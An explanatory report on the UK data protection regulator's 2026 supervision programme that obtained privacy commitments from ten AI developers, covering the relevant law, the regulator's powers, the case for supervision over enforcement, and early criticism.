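# The UK data protection regulator's 2026 commitments from ten AI developers: supervision in place of enforcement, and how it was received

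## The UK data protection regulator, the law and its powers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, oversees how organisations use personal data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten large developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many other products, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to do so. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the ten as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO obtained the changes through supervision, which means continuing scrutiny through questions, document review and meetings. It issued no fines or formal orders. In The Next Web's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) reported that the programme also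 included Elon Musk's xAI until the ICO paused that work to investigate the Grok chatbot formally. The ICO also acknowledged that current methods of training these models make it technically hard to comply with UK data protection law.

### The regulator and the 2025 Act

Until 30 September 2026 the ICO was a corporation sole, meaning that a single office-holder, the Information Commissioner, legally held all its powers and duties. Staff acted on authority delegated by the Commissioner. On that day the Information Commission replaced it. The Commission is a body corporate whose executive and non-executive members make decisions collectively. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers are unchanged, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Lawyers and journalists use both names,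 and "ICO" can refer to either body. References to the Information Commissioner in older legislation now mean the Commission.

In February 2026, before the handover, the ICO commissioned an independent investigation into the conduct of the then Commissioner, who resigned after it upheld multiple allegations. The new body therefore started work under an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, with seven new non-executive members and no permanent chair. On 26 November the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to examine the wider organisation, including its relationship with the government department that sponsors it (Nandy, 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*).

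The change of form comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act amends the two laws that matter most for AI developers and replaces neither of them. One is the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit; the other is the Data Protection Act 2018, which contains most of the ICO's powers. Parliament passed the 2025 Act in June of that year, and ministers then brought it into force in stages:

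- On 20 August 2025 most of the section that creates the Information Commission took effect, although the Commissioner kept the job for another year.
- On 5 February 2026 most of the remaining data protection provisions followed, the new investigatory powers among them, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).
- On 19 June 2026 organisations came under a duty to have a procedure for data protection complaints.
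- On 30 September 2026 the Commissioner's functions passed to the Commission.

So when the ICO made its October announcement, it already held the Act's new powers to investigate AI developers.

The Act also gave the regulator a principal objective. The ICO's draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (31 October 2025) summarises it in two parts. The regulator must ensure that personal data is suitably protected, weighing the interests of the people concerned, the organisations using the data and the wider public, and it must encourage public trust in how organisations handle personal data. It must also consider the desirability of innovation and competition, the needs of crime prevention and national security, and the particular vulnerability of children. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires it to consider economic growth as well, and the ICO's supporters and critics disagree,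 among other things, about how much growth should count.

The Act's main additions to the ICO's powers are investigative. The ICO can now compel a person to attend an interview and answer questions. It can also require a company to obtain a report from an "approved person", which the law firm Clifford Chance's *UK ICO consults on new data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025) explains as a third-party expert firm. The ICO could in principle use this power to have outside engineers check whether an AI developer's filter for removing personal data from training material works, instead of relying on the developer's own description.

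The law was in place before some of its supporting documents were ready. In *One year on* (2026), published that June, the ICO said it preferred to issue guidance before using the new powers but would use them without guidance in the most serious cases. At that point, the enforcement guidance was still a draft and work was only starting on the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code was still to come in October.

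### How personal data gets into a foundation model

Personal data is any information relating to a living person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. For example, a pseudonymous forum account qualifies if its posts mention a small town, an unusual job and an illness that together point to one resident. Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* records that the ICO had to correct organisations that limited their compliance work to "personally identifiable information", a narrower category.

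The largest source of personal data is the training data. To train a language model, a developer runs an enormous body of text through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Much of that text is scraped, meaning that automated programs copy it from public websites. It includes news stories, CVs, court reports, reviews and decades of forum arguments, so a person who has never used a chatbot may well be in the training data of several. That person has no account with the developer and usually no way of knowing. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) describes a licensing alternative that respondents put to the ICO, in which publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO answered that a developer who scrapes must show why scraping is necessary.

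Developers also receive personal data through conversations, because people type their symptoms, debts and marital troubles into chatbots and upload files. The developer has to process this material to produce a reply, and may also keep it and use it to train later models. Much of it is about other people, as when a user pastes in a colleague's email and asks for help answering it. Because the developer deals with users directly, it can tell them what happens to their chats and offer a setting that keeps those chats out of training, neither of which is easy to do for someone whose blog post was scraped.

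When asked about a named person, a model may repeat a detail from its training data nearly word for word or produce a plausible falsehood, such as a conviction the person never had. Both are information about an identifiable person, so both fall under the law, and the false statement also raises a question under the UK GDPR's separate requirement of accuracy. A common safeguard is an output filter, a program that checks the reply and blocks it if it contains, say, a particular name, but leaves the model itself unchanged. A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* notes the ICO's view that filtering does not amount to deletion, which matters to anyone exercising the right to have their data erased. The ICO had already said by the end of 2024 that a model can itself contain personal data.

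### Who answers for the data, and on what grounds

The UK GDPR places most of its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. A *processor* handles data on a controller's instructions. If a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website, the bank is a controller, and the cloud company that stores the transcripts for it is a processor. A developer that picks the training data for its own model is a controller for the training. The same developer can be a processor when it runs the finished model for a business customer and uses the customer's data for nothing else. The UK GDPR also covers companies based abroad that offer goods or services to people in the UK.

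Every controller needs a *lawful basis*, one of the UK GDPR's grounds for using personal data. A shop that uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel relies on its contract with that customer. Other bases include consent, legal obligation and "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation pursue its own or somebody else's interests so long as people's rights do not outweigh them. According to *The Law and AI*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, the ICO regards legitimate interests as the only basis available for training on scraped personal data. A developer has no contract with the millions of people whose words it scrapes, and no practical way to ask for their consent.

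A controller that relies on this basis must be able to justify it, usually with a *legitimate interests assessment*, a written test in three steps. The controller states its purpose, asks whether it needs the data to achieve that purpose, and weighs its interest against the effect on people. A developer that wants to scrape a parenting forum would have to explain what the posts add to the model, why licensed text would not do, and whether parents who posted there ten years ago could reasonably have expected their posts to be scraped. The ICO's point about licensing applies at the second step, which tests necessity.

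*Special category data* is data on health, religion, sexuality, ethnicity and similar matters, such as a post in which a named person describes being treated for depression. Before using it, a controller must satisfy an extra legal condition on top of a lawful basis. One such condition is explicit consent, and another is that the person the data describes has plainly made it public. Both are hard to meet when scraping in bulk, because a post may well be about somebody other than its author.

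An *impact assessment* (formally a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks that processing poses to people. A controller must complete one before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Before training a model on users' chats, for example, a developer would record the risk that the model repeats one user's medical history to another, and how the developer will prevent that. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the controller must consult the ICO before starting the processing.

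### The ICO's tools, from lightest to heaviest

| Tool | What triggers it | Publication | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The ICO's own choice, or a legal duty to write a code | Always | None |
| Supervision | The ICO's own priorities; no suspicion of a breach needed | At the ICO's discretion | None, since it imposes nothing |
| Audit | The company's agreement, or an assessment notice that compels it | Often a summary | Against an assessment notice only |
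| Information notice | The ICO reasonably needs information for its work | Rarely | To a tribunal |
| Reprimand | The company's processing has broken the law | Normally | None |
| Enforcement notice | A past or continuing failure to comply | Normally | To a tribunal |
| Fine (penalty notice) | A breach serious enough to merit one, or failure to obey a notice | Normally | To a tribunal, including on the amount |

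Where the table shows no appeal, a company can still ask a court for judicial review, which considers whether the ICO acted lawfully but not whether its decision was right on the merits. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears the appeals, can also review the facts and replace the ICO's notice with a different one.

Guidance is not directly binding, though courts and tribunals must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant. Supervision relies on voluntary cooperation, but the ICO can fall back on an information notice, which requires a controller to provide information. It can send one without suspecting the controller of wrongdoing. A company that ignores the notice risks a fine, and one that knowingly gives a false answer commits a criminal offence.

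The ICO will normally open an investigation before using its stronger powers. Under its draft guidance, an investigation is open only once the ICO has sent the company a case opening letter, and informal enquiries made during policy or engagement work do not count. A developer can therefore answer the regulator's questions for a year or more without being under investigation. When deciding whether to open an investigation, the ICO considers how much harm the processing risks and whether it is continuing, how many people it affects, the need to deter others, the company's record, and the resources the investigation would need. The ICO lists its own monitoring and engagement among the sources of investigations, so what a developer discloses under supervision can become part of one.

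A reprimand is a formal finding that a company's processing has broken the law. It carries no penalty and works mostly through publicity. The law firm Kingsley Napley urges organisations to consider the reputational effect of publication when they deal with the ICO. A warning is the equivalent for processing that has not yet begun.

An enforcement notice can order a company to take a step or to stop doing something, such as training on a certain kind of data. Except in urgent cases, an appeal suspends the order until the tribunal decides. The draft guidance says that before issuing a notice, the ICO must consider whether it is likely to work and whether its costs are out of proportion to its aim. The law firm Bird & Bird argues in *ICO enforcement consultation* that the ICO should also not act against one company alone where the practice at issue is central to competing in an industry, because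 this would leave the company at a disadvantage to its peers. This argument would cover scraping, which is central to competing in AI.

The maximum fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion would face at most £400 million. This maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles, the rules on lawful basis and special category data, and people's rights, and to disobeying an enforcement notice. For failings such as a missing impact assessment, the maximum is £8.7 million or 2%. The 2025 Act extended the higher maximum to the separate rules on cookies and marketing messages, which have little to do with training a model. Before imposing a fine, the ICO must tell the company what it intends and hear its response. In the draft guidance, the ICO proposes reducing fines for companies that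 settle.

### The legal standing of a commitment

A developer's commitment under supervision falls outside these formal tools. The ICO makes no finding of breach when it receives one, and the developer has nothing to appeal against. The closest match in the ICO's own procedure is "accepting assurances", which its *Enforcement procedural guidance consultation* describes as one way of resolving an issue without statutory powers. Under competition law, the UK's competition authority can accept commitments that bind the company and that a court will enforce, but the Data Protection Act 2018 has no equivalent.

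A developer must comply with the UK GDPR regardless of what it has promised. Suppose a developer tells the ICO that it will explain more clearly how it uses people's chats, and then does nothing. The ICO cannot fine it for breaking that promise. But the UK GDPR already requires controllers to give people clear information about how they use their data. If the developer's existing notice falls short, the ICO can investigate, order the developer to correct it and impose a fine. Users harmed by the breach can also seek compensation in court without waiting for the ICO to act.

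## How the ICO supervised eleven developers and what ten of them promised

The ten companies' commitments came from a supervision programme that the ICO set up in 2025. The ICO published the results on 8 October 2026 in a report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development: our work to create regulatory certainty*. On the same day it set out what it expects of every generative AI developer, including those outside the programme.

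### From consultation to supervision

In January 2024 the ICO opened a series of consultations on how data protection law applies to generative AI. The series covered five areas and drew more than 200 responses. That December the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk reported in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) that the ICO had refined its position on two of the areas: the lawful basis for training on scraped data, and how developers should build people's rights into their models. Almond also described "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. Clearer information about training is one of the main things the ICO obtained two years later.

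By then the ICO was already questioning individual companies. Its disclosure record *IC-335210-T7S5* (2024), dated 29 October, concerns copies of the information requests it had sent to X, Meta, LinkedIn, Spotify, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The requests covered each company's lawful basis for using information to train AI, and its impact assessments.

Stan writes that the ICO set up the programme in 2025, but also that the changes followed two years of scrutiny. A programme set up in 2025 would have been at most 21 months old in October 2026, so the two years probably run from the information requests of autumn 2024. If so, the ICO questioned some companies first and organised the work into a programme afterwards. The two years would then apply to only four of the ten developers, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, because the other six did not receive the 2024 requests.

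In January, before the October report, the ICO (2026) announced that Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta had changed generative AI products after it engaged with them. It said the changes improved transparency and security, and paused some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO estimated that 18 million people would benefit, but that figure is its estimate of all AI users in the UK, many of whom may not use these products.

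### Which companies, and why

The ICO chose eleven companies. Stan says it selected them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market, and their use of higher-risk training data. GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement* had mentioned the ICO's work with eleven developers before the report came out.

It is less clear how the ICO weighed the criteria. Market share would explain the choice of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products reach a very large part of the public. It is a weaker explanation for Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, or for Stability AI, a London company best known for its image generator. Training data may have counted for more in Stability AI's case, because image generators learn from vast numbers of scraped pictures, many of which show identifiable people. A data protection regulator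 would probably also treat health information, children's data and private chatbot conversations as higher-risk.

The ICO has not cleared the companies it left out, such as France's Mistral and China's Alibaba. They have the same duties as the eleven developers wherever the UK GDPR applies to them.

The eleventh company is xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI for the Grok investigation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that xAI refused to make a commitment. "Ten out of eleven" therefore does not measure how many companies were willing to cooperate.

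### How the ICO examined the developers

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that the ICO monitored the developers and engaged with them to scrutinise how they approached compliance, aiming to drive improvements. Much of this seems to have been work on documents. The 2024 requests covered impact assessments, and one of the later commitments concerns a legitimate interests assessment. A regulator can question both kinds of document. If an impact assessment does not mention the risk that a model will repeat scraped phone numbers, the ICO can ask why, and the developer then has to add a safeguard or explain why the existing ones are enough.

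The ICO began questioning DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, by writing to ask about its approach to data protection for UK residents, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO seeks answers from DeepSeek as privacy fears grow*. Regulators in France, Germany and Ireland were also asking DeepSeek how it handled personal information, including whether it stored the information in China. An ICO spokesperson said at the time that the regulator was actively monitoring the major developers of generative AI.

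A document review can show that a developer has thought about a risk and chosen a safeguard, but someone has to test the safeguard to find out whether it works. Privacy Laws & Business does not mention any technical testing by the ICO. For much of the programme, the ICO also could not have ordered a company to commission an outside expert's report, because that power took effect only in February 2026.

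Outsiders can see little of these exchanges. The ICO withheld part of the information when someone asked for copies of its 2024 requests. The Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence for its staff to disclose non-public information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. The public therefore depends on what the ICO chooses to summarise and what the companies publish.

### What the ten companies did or promised

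DIGIT lists three kinds of change across the ten companies: plainer explanations of what they do with personal data, better ways for people to use their legal rights, and more rigorous assessment of safeguards. The ICO says the companies "have made, or committed to make" these changes, a phrase that doesn't distinguish finished work from promises.

Privacy Laws & Business reports that Anthropic has made its change and Apple has promised one. It gives no deadline for Apple. It says the other eight have made changes but does not describe them, and given the ICO's broader wording, some of those changes may still be promises. The table shows these eight as "not described". It also includes the earlier contacts with the ICO mentioned above, with a dash where there are none.

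| Developer | Earlier contact with the ICO | Change made | Change promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | Not described | Not described |
| Anthropic | – | Updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the distinct purposes for which it uses personal data while developing models | None reported |
| Apple | – | None reported | Will add details to its privacy documentation and legitimate interests assessment: the purposes of processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters |
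| Cohere | – | Not described | Not described |
| DeepSeek | Letter about UK residents' data | Not described | Not described |
| Google | Information request by October 2024 | Not described | Not described |
| Meta | Information request by October 2024; product changes reported in January 2026 | Not described | Not described |
| Microsoft | Information request by October 2024; product changes reported in January 2026 | Not described | Not described |
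| OpenAI | Information request by October 2024 | Not described | Not described |
| Stability AI | – | Not described | Not described |

Anthropic's change is for people who have never used its products but whose data may be in its training material. A developer may collect web pages, filter them, train a model on what is left, and later test whether the model reveals private information. Each of these activities can have its own purpose, and a data controller must be able to justify each one. If a privacy policy says only that the company uses data "to develop AI", readers cannot tell whether their old blog posts were used for training or only to test a filter. A policy that separates the purposes gives them something specific to object to. However, it does not change what the company collects, and it helps only people who know the policy exists.

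Apple's commitment covers its public privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment. The assessment is mainly for Apple and the regulator, and the UK GDPR does not require a company to publish it. Outsiders will be able to check on Apple's website whether it has kept its promise about the privacy documentation, but will probably have to rely on the ICO for the assessment.

An exclusion filter removes material before training, for example by dropping pages from sites that list home addresses. A good filter reduces the effect on people, so the ICO needs to know about the filters to judge the assessment's balancing step. As reported, Apple promised to describe its filters, but not to add new ones or make the existing ones stricter.

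Both examples are improvements in how a company explains its processing. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told DIGIT and other outlets that the commitments would help people "better understand and control" how companies use their data. Anthropic's new policy supports the claim about understanding, but neither example gives people any new control. The ICO also mentioned stronger mechanisms for exercising rights, which suggests that other companies did more on control, but the press accounts do not say which companies or what they built. The results announced in January went further than either example, because the ICO said then that its engagement had stopped some processing.

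### What the ICO expects of every developer

Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists four things that developers must do when they use personal data to train models:

- identify a lawful basis
- provide meaningful transparency
- enable people to exercise their rights
- show that they have safeguards that materially reduce risk

These largely restate existing duties under the UK GDPR.

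A developer has to identify a lawful basis for each purpose. If it relies on legitimate interests to train on scraped web pages, it still has to identify a basis for training on customers' chats, where it could ask for consent. None of the three kinds of change the ICO announced changes the lawful basis. Apple's promise comes closest, since it strengthens the written case for legitimate interests.

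A privacy notice that only mentions "publicly available information" is not enough for "meaningful" transparency. In 2024 Almond asked developers for accessible, specific information. For scraped data, this might mean stating which kinds of website a developer copies, what period the data covers, what its filters remove and how people can object. The quality of the notice matters a great deal because a developer that cannot realistically contact everyone whose data it has scraped has to publish the information instead.

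These rights include getting a copy of one's data, correcting it, having it erased and objecting to its use. They are easiest to honour before training begins, when a developer can still remove a person's pages from the dataset. After training, there may be no separate record to delete. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts this as an open problem. A developer with an excellent request form could therefore still be unable to do everything a person asks.

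The ICO expects developers to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, but not that they eliminate it. According to Poireault, the ICO is concerned about growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, including email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that give software access to an online service. A developer could show that a safeguard reduces this risk by attacking its own model with and without it and comparing how much personal data comes out each time, which would be much stronger evidence than a statement that it "uses filters".

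In *Mind the gap*, Jameson sorts the ICO's expectations into five topics. Three of them match Poireault's list: transparency, lawful basis and people's rights. The ICO has taken legal positions on the other two, which are special category data and whether models contain personal data.

### Monitoring the commitments

The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress. Poireault quotes it as promising a "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate" approach. It will continue to work with developers that engage constructively and try to improve, and it will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards.

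These statements contain no timetable and no penalty for a missed commitment. They also make intervention depend on harm or weak safeguards, and a developer can break a promise when neither is present. If it publishes a revised privacy notice six months late, for instance, the delay may not obviously harm anyone, even if the old notice broke the law.

Some commitments are much easier to check than others. The ICO can read a new privacy policy on the day a company publishes it, and can ask for a copy of a legitimate interests assessment. To judge a mechanism for exercising rights, it would need to know how the company handles the requests people send. Complaints could help show this, because organisations have been required to have a complaints procedure since June. Tougher assessments of safeguards are the hardest to verify, because an assessment can be longer and more detailed and still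 be wrong about how the model behaves.

The standard may also rise over time. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as expecting privacy-enhancing technologies and other safeguards to keep maturing. One such technology is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data influences the finished model. At present it tends to make models less capable. If that effect shrinks, the ICO could reasonably expect more developers to use it, and a safeguard it accepted in 2026 might no longer be enough. Where better safeguards alone will not solve the problem, the ICO is raising the current law's limitations with the government.

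On 8 October, the day it announced the commitments, the ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents. The call therefore cannot have produced the commitments, although according to the summary line of Poireault's article the ten companies made them "following" it. Responses were due by 20 November, and the ICO will use them for future guidance and for the statutory code.

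## The case for supervising before enforcing

The ICO has justified supervision mainly in terms of trust. When it announced the ten companies' commitments, Richard Nevinson said that realising the benefits of AI "depends on trust and transparency", Poireault reports. People who do not know what a company does with their information have a reason to avoid its products, so a regulator that obtains clearer explanations can both protect people and help the technology spread. In February 2026, when it joined regulators abroad in a statement on AI-generated images, the ICO (2026) had already called public trust "foundational to the successful adoption and use of AI" and promised to act wherever it found that organisations had not met their obligations.

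The ICO's case also depends on timing. The ICO has said it will intervene over "avoidable harm", which can be read as harm that developers can prevent today. A filter can stop a chatbot from giving out a phone number, but deleting one person's data from a finished model remains an open problem. On this reading, the ICO can insist on the filter now and return to deletion when the technology allows it. If it ordered deletion today, the developer would have to appeal, retrain the model at great cost or withdraw it. Stan quotes Nevinson as saying the ICO had secured "real commitments", "even in a fast-moving and complex area".

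### Reach, information, uncertain law and cost

The most obvious practical advantage of supervision is that it covers many companies quickly. A fine binds only the company that receives it, and that company can appeal. The ICO fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022, and more than three years later the tribunals were still considering whether UK data protection law covered the company's activities. Through supervision, the ICO obtained changes or promises from ten companies in at most 21 months. Dealing with them together also avoided putting one company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

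The programme looks slower when judged by progress on the problem itself. Twenty-two months after Almond criticised the industry's lack of transparency, Apple had still only promised to say more about its training data. The argument that supervision is faster than litigation therefore holds mostly for changes that companies can make easily, such as rewriting a privacy policy. The best sign that supervision can achieve more is the pause in some processing that the ICO announced in January in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), because a pause can delay a product.

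Companies also tend to tell a regulator more when they are not preparing a defence. Once a formal investigation opens, lawyers check every answer, and engineers stop speculating about what might go wrong. Under supervision, a developer might show the ICO a draft risk assessment or admit that a filter works badly in some languages. The ICO can compel answers, but only to questions it thinks to ask, and with a new technology it may not know which questions matter.

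The ICO can use what it learns under supervision to open an investigation, which weakens this argument. A well-advised developer will therefore be careful about what it says from the first meeting. Supervision probably still brings out more information than litigation would, but outsiders cannot check how much more because the exchanges are confidential.

The law is unsettled in places, so a contested fine is a risky first step. Jameson writes that none of the legal conditions for using special category data fits model development neatly. If the ICO fined a developer for scraping such data, the developer could tell the tribunal that no company knows how to comply and cite the ICO's acknowledgement of the difficulty. A defeat would weaken the ICO's position against every other developer. It may also be unfair to punish a company under a rule whose meaning the regulator is still working out.

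However, courts and tribunals settle the law by deciding cases, and as long as the ICO only supervises, its view of special category data remains its own opinion. Some of the law is also already clear. The duty to tell people how their data is used is older than chatbots, and Anthropic's and Apple's changes mostly concern that duty. Legal uncertainty is therefore a good reason for patience about special category data and deletion, but not about privacy notices, where the programme has produced the most results. The argument from uncertainty will also weaken once the statutory code of practice is in force. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the ICO to use the finished code as its benchmark for good practice (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

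Finally, the ICO has limited staff and money. It oversees almost every organisation in the country that handles personal data, from hospitals to letting agents, and several of the ten developers are among the richest companies in the world. Ten simultaneous investigations, each with a likely appeal, would take staff away from its other work. But limited resources are also a reason to bring one well-chosen case, because other companies will read the decision and adjust without the ICO having to investigate them. Supervision also takes staff and money, because the ICO has to keep checking ten companies for as long as they train models. Limited resources explain why the ICO did not investigate all of the developers, but they do not show that it should investigate none, and it has opened formal investigations over Grok.

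### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory behind this approach comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They began with the problem that some companies want to obey the law, others obey only when they would lose more by breaking it, and regulators cannot tell them apart in advance. Treating them all as cheats antagonises the willing ones, who then do the minimum and contest everything, but trusting them all lets the cheats take advantage.

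They proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and then respond to how each company behaves. They drew the regulator's tools as a pyramid. Persuasion is the base, where most cases should end. Above it are warnings, then penalties, and at the top the power to stop a company operating. The regulator moves up when a company does not cooperate and back down when it does. Companies that want to comply never face the upper levels, while the others learn that resistance brings harsher measures.

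Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed part of the reasoning from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. If a company and a regulator deal with each other only once, the company does best by evading the rules while the regulator is lenient, so a regulator that expects this will be harsh from the start. The result is an expensive fight that neither wanted. If they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, the company has to weigh what it saves by evading now against harsher treatment later, and cooperation can become the better choice for both.

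The theory therefore works only if companies believe they could be penalised. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer £20 million and the highest possible fine is £400 million. A developer that cared only about money would install the safeguard only if it put the chance of that fine above 5%. Real companies also care about their reputation, and many of their staff want to obey the law, so persuasion can work even when a fine is less likely than that. But if companies come to think that the regulator will never move up the pyramid, the cheats have no reason to cooperate.

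The ICO's programme meets several of the theory's conditions. The ICO has tools at every level of the pyramid. It will also deal with the same companies repeatedly, because they keep training new models and it is monitoring their promises.

The ICO's approach only partly meets the condition that the regulator can tell who is cooperating. If the ICO relies mainly on documents, a company with good paperwork and a poor filter could appear cooperative.

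Credible escalation is the condition most in doubt. Critics complain that the ICO rarely uses its strongest powers, and the regulator has attached no penalty to a missed commitment. The Grok investigations show that it will go beyond supervision when the harm looks serious, but not that it will do so when a company merely misses a commitment, which is the case the theory depends on.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator and a company that meet often might grow too close. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the right to take companies to court. The ICO's programme largely fails to meet these conditions. Individuals in the UK can sue over a breach that harms them, but no public interest group is known to have taken part in the ICO's talks with developers.

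### The growth commitments and the change of government

The ICO ran the programme while ministers were pressing regulators to support economic growth. In January 2025 the then Information Commissioner gave the government five commitments. The first was to produce a single set of rules for organisations that develop or use AI. The others were to cut compliance costs for small businesses, to seek a scheme that would let companies test new ideas while temporarily exempt from some rules, to review consent requirements for low-risk online advertising, and to make it easier to send data abroad.

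A year later, on 30 January 2026, the ICO (2026) wrote to the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary to report progress. It said the single set of rules would become the statutory code and make the UK "the destination of choice" for developers testing ideas before they enter the European market. It estimated its own value to UK businesses at around £233 million over five years. The law firm Slaughter and May read the letter as a sign of sustained commitment to supporting innovation and growth.

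In the same month the technology and business secretaries jointly asked the ICO to produce, by the end of May, a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, promising the code of practice, guidance on AI agents and help for consumers as AI services become more personalised. Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* reports that the ICO also undertook to work with major technology companies so that their products handle data transparently and with attention to privacy. None of the six undertakings it lists concerns enforcement. GRIP's *UK information watchdog publishes details of 2026/27 AI workplan* quotes the ICO as wanting to "empower and support organisations" that develop and use AI. The law firm Burges Salmon saw the plan as more demanding. Ward's *Artificial intelligence ICO set outs its plan for safe AI innovation* advises companies that the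 ICO does not want to slow the adoption of AI but expects them to build in compliance from the outset.

The ICO was already questioning four of the ten developers in October 2024, before it made its five growth commitments, and none of those was a commitment to treat AI developers leniently. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that the ICO chose supervision to please ministers. But it set up the formal programme in 2025, after making the commitments, and they may well have made it less willing to move from questions to orders.

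The politicians who received the January letter have since lost the posts they held then. Keir Starmer was still prime minister on 8 June, when he gave the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, but by late September Andy Burnham, also of Labour, had replaced him. John Healey is now chancellor and Jonathan Reynolds is business secretary.

Burnham speaks more forcefully about AI than the growth letters did. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports his view that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he called for international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the subject. Even so, he also used persuasion with the companies, asking them to be transparent and offering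 them independent evaluation of their models.

His ministers have been cautious about a new AI law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Reynolds told the BBC in December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Narayan did promise to legislate "wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He also recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Supporters of the ICO could cite this history to defend building expertise through supervision, but critics could reply that Narayan was talking about enforcing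 the law.

Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that the new government has kept the target of cutting the administrative burden on business by 25% before the end of the Parliament, which ministers expect to save £5.6 billion a year. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, argue that the government should also control the cost of what rules require, beyond the cost of demonstrating compliance. The ICO's programme fits awkwardly with the existing target, because a longer legitimate interests assessment is the sort of paperwork the target is meant to reduce. Its best defence is that the extra work falls on a few very large companies, and not on the small firms that spend the most time on compliance for their size. Survey figures cited by Kingman and Vadera show the smallest firms spending about eighteen times as much time per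 employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

### What the developers have said

None of the ten developers appears to have commented publicly on the programme, and neither Stan nor Poireault quotes one. This leaves a gap in the case for supervision, because the developers know best whether the ICO's questions changed their plans or only how they described them.

Some of them have since made separate voluntary promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted these ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. The ICO did not negotiate them. The signatures suggest that these companies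 are comfortable making promises in the UK, but a company hoping to avoid binding rules would have as much reason to sign as one that meant to keep its word.

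## The case that promises are too weak a remedy

Critics of the ICO argue that a regulator with legal powers should use them, and that companies will largely ignore one that mostly asks for improvements. They have made this argument about the ICO's work as a whole, mostly before October 2026. In their reports on the ten developers' commitments, Poireault, DIGIT and Stan quote only the ICO. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that made much of the earlier criticism, does not appear to have responded to the announcement. Its objections and those of its allies are still relevant to the commitments, some more than others.

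### No remedy for past use

The only changes known in any detail are to what a company will explain in future. Suppose a woman wrote about her depression on a public forum in 2015, under her own name, and a developer later trained a model on the post. She may now learn from a better privacy policy that this could have happened, but the policy does not remove her post from the model.

She could sue for compensation, but she would have to show that the developer used her post unlawfully and that this harmed her. The case would probably cost far more than she could win, and sharing the cost with others is difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the man who brought it had not shown what damage each had suffered. The case concerned the law before the GDPR, but it has discouraged similar claims since.

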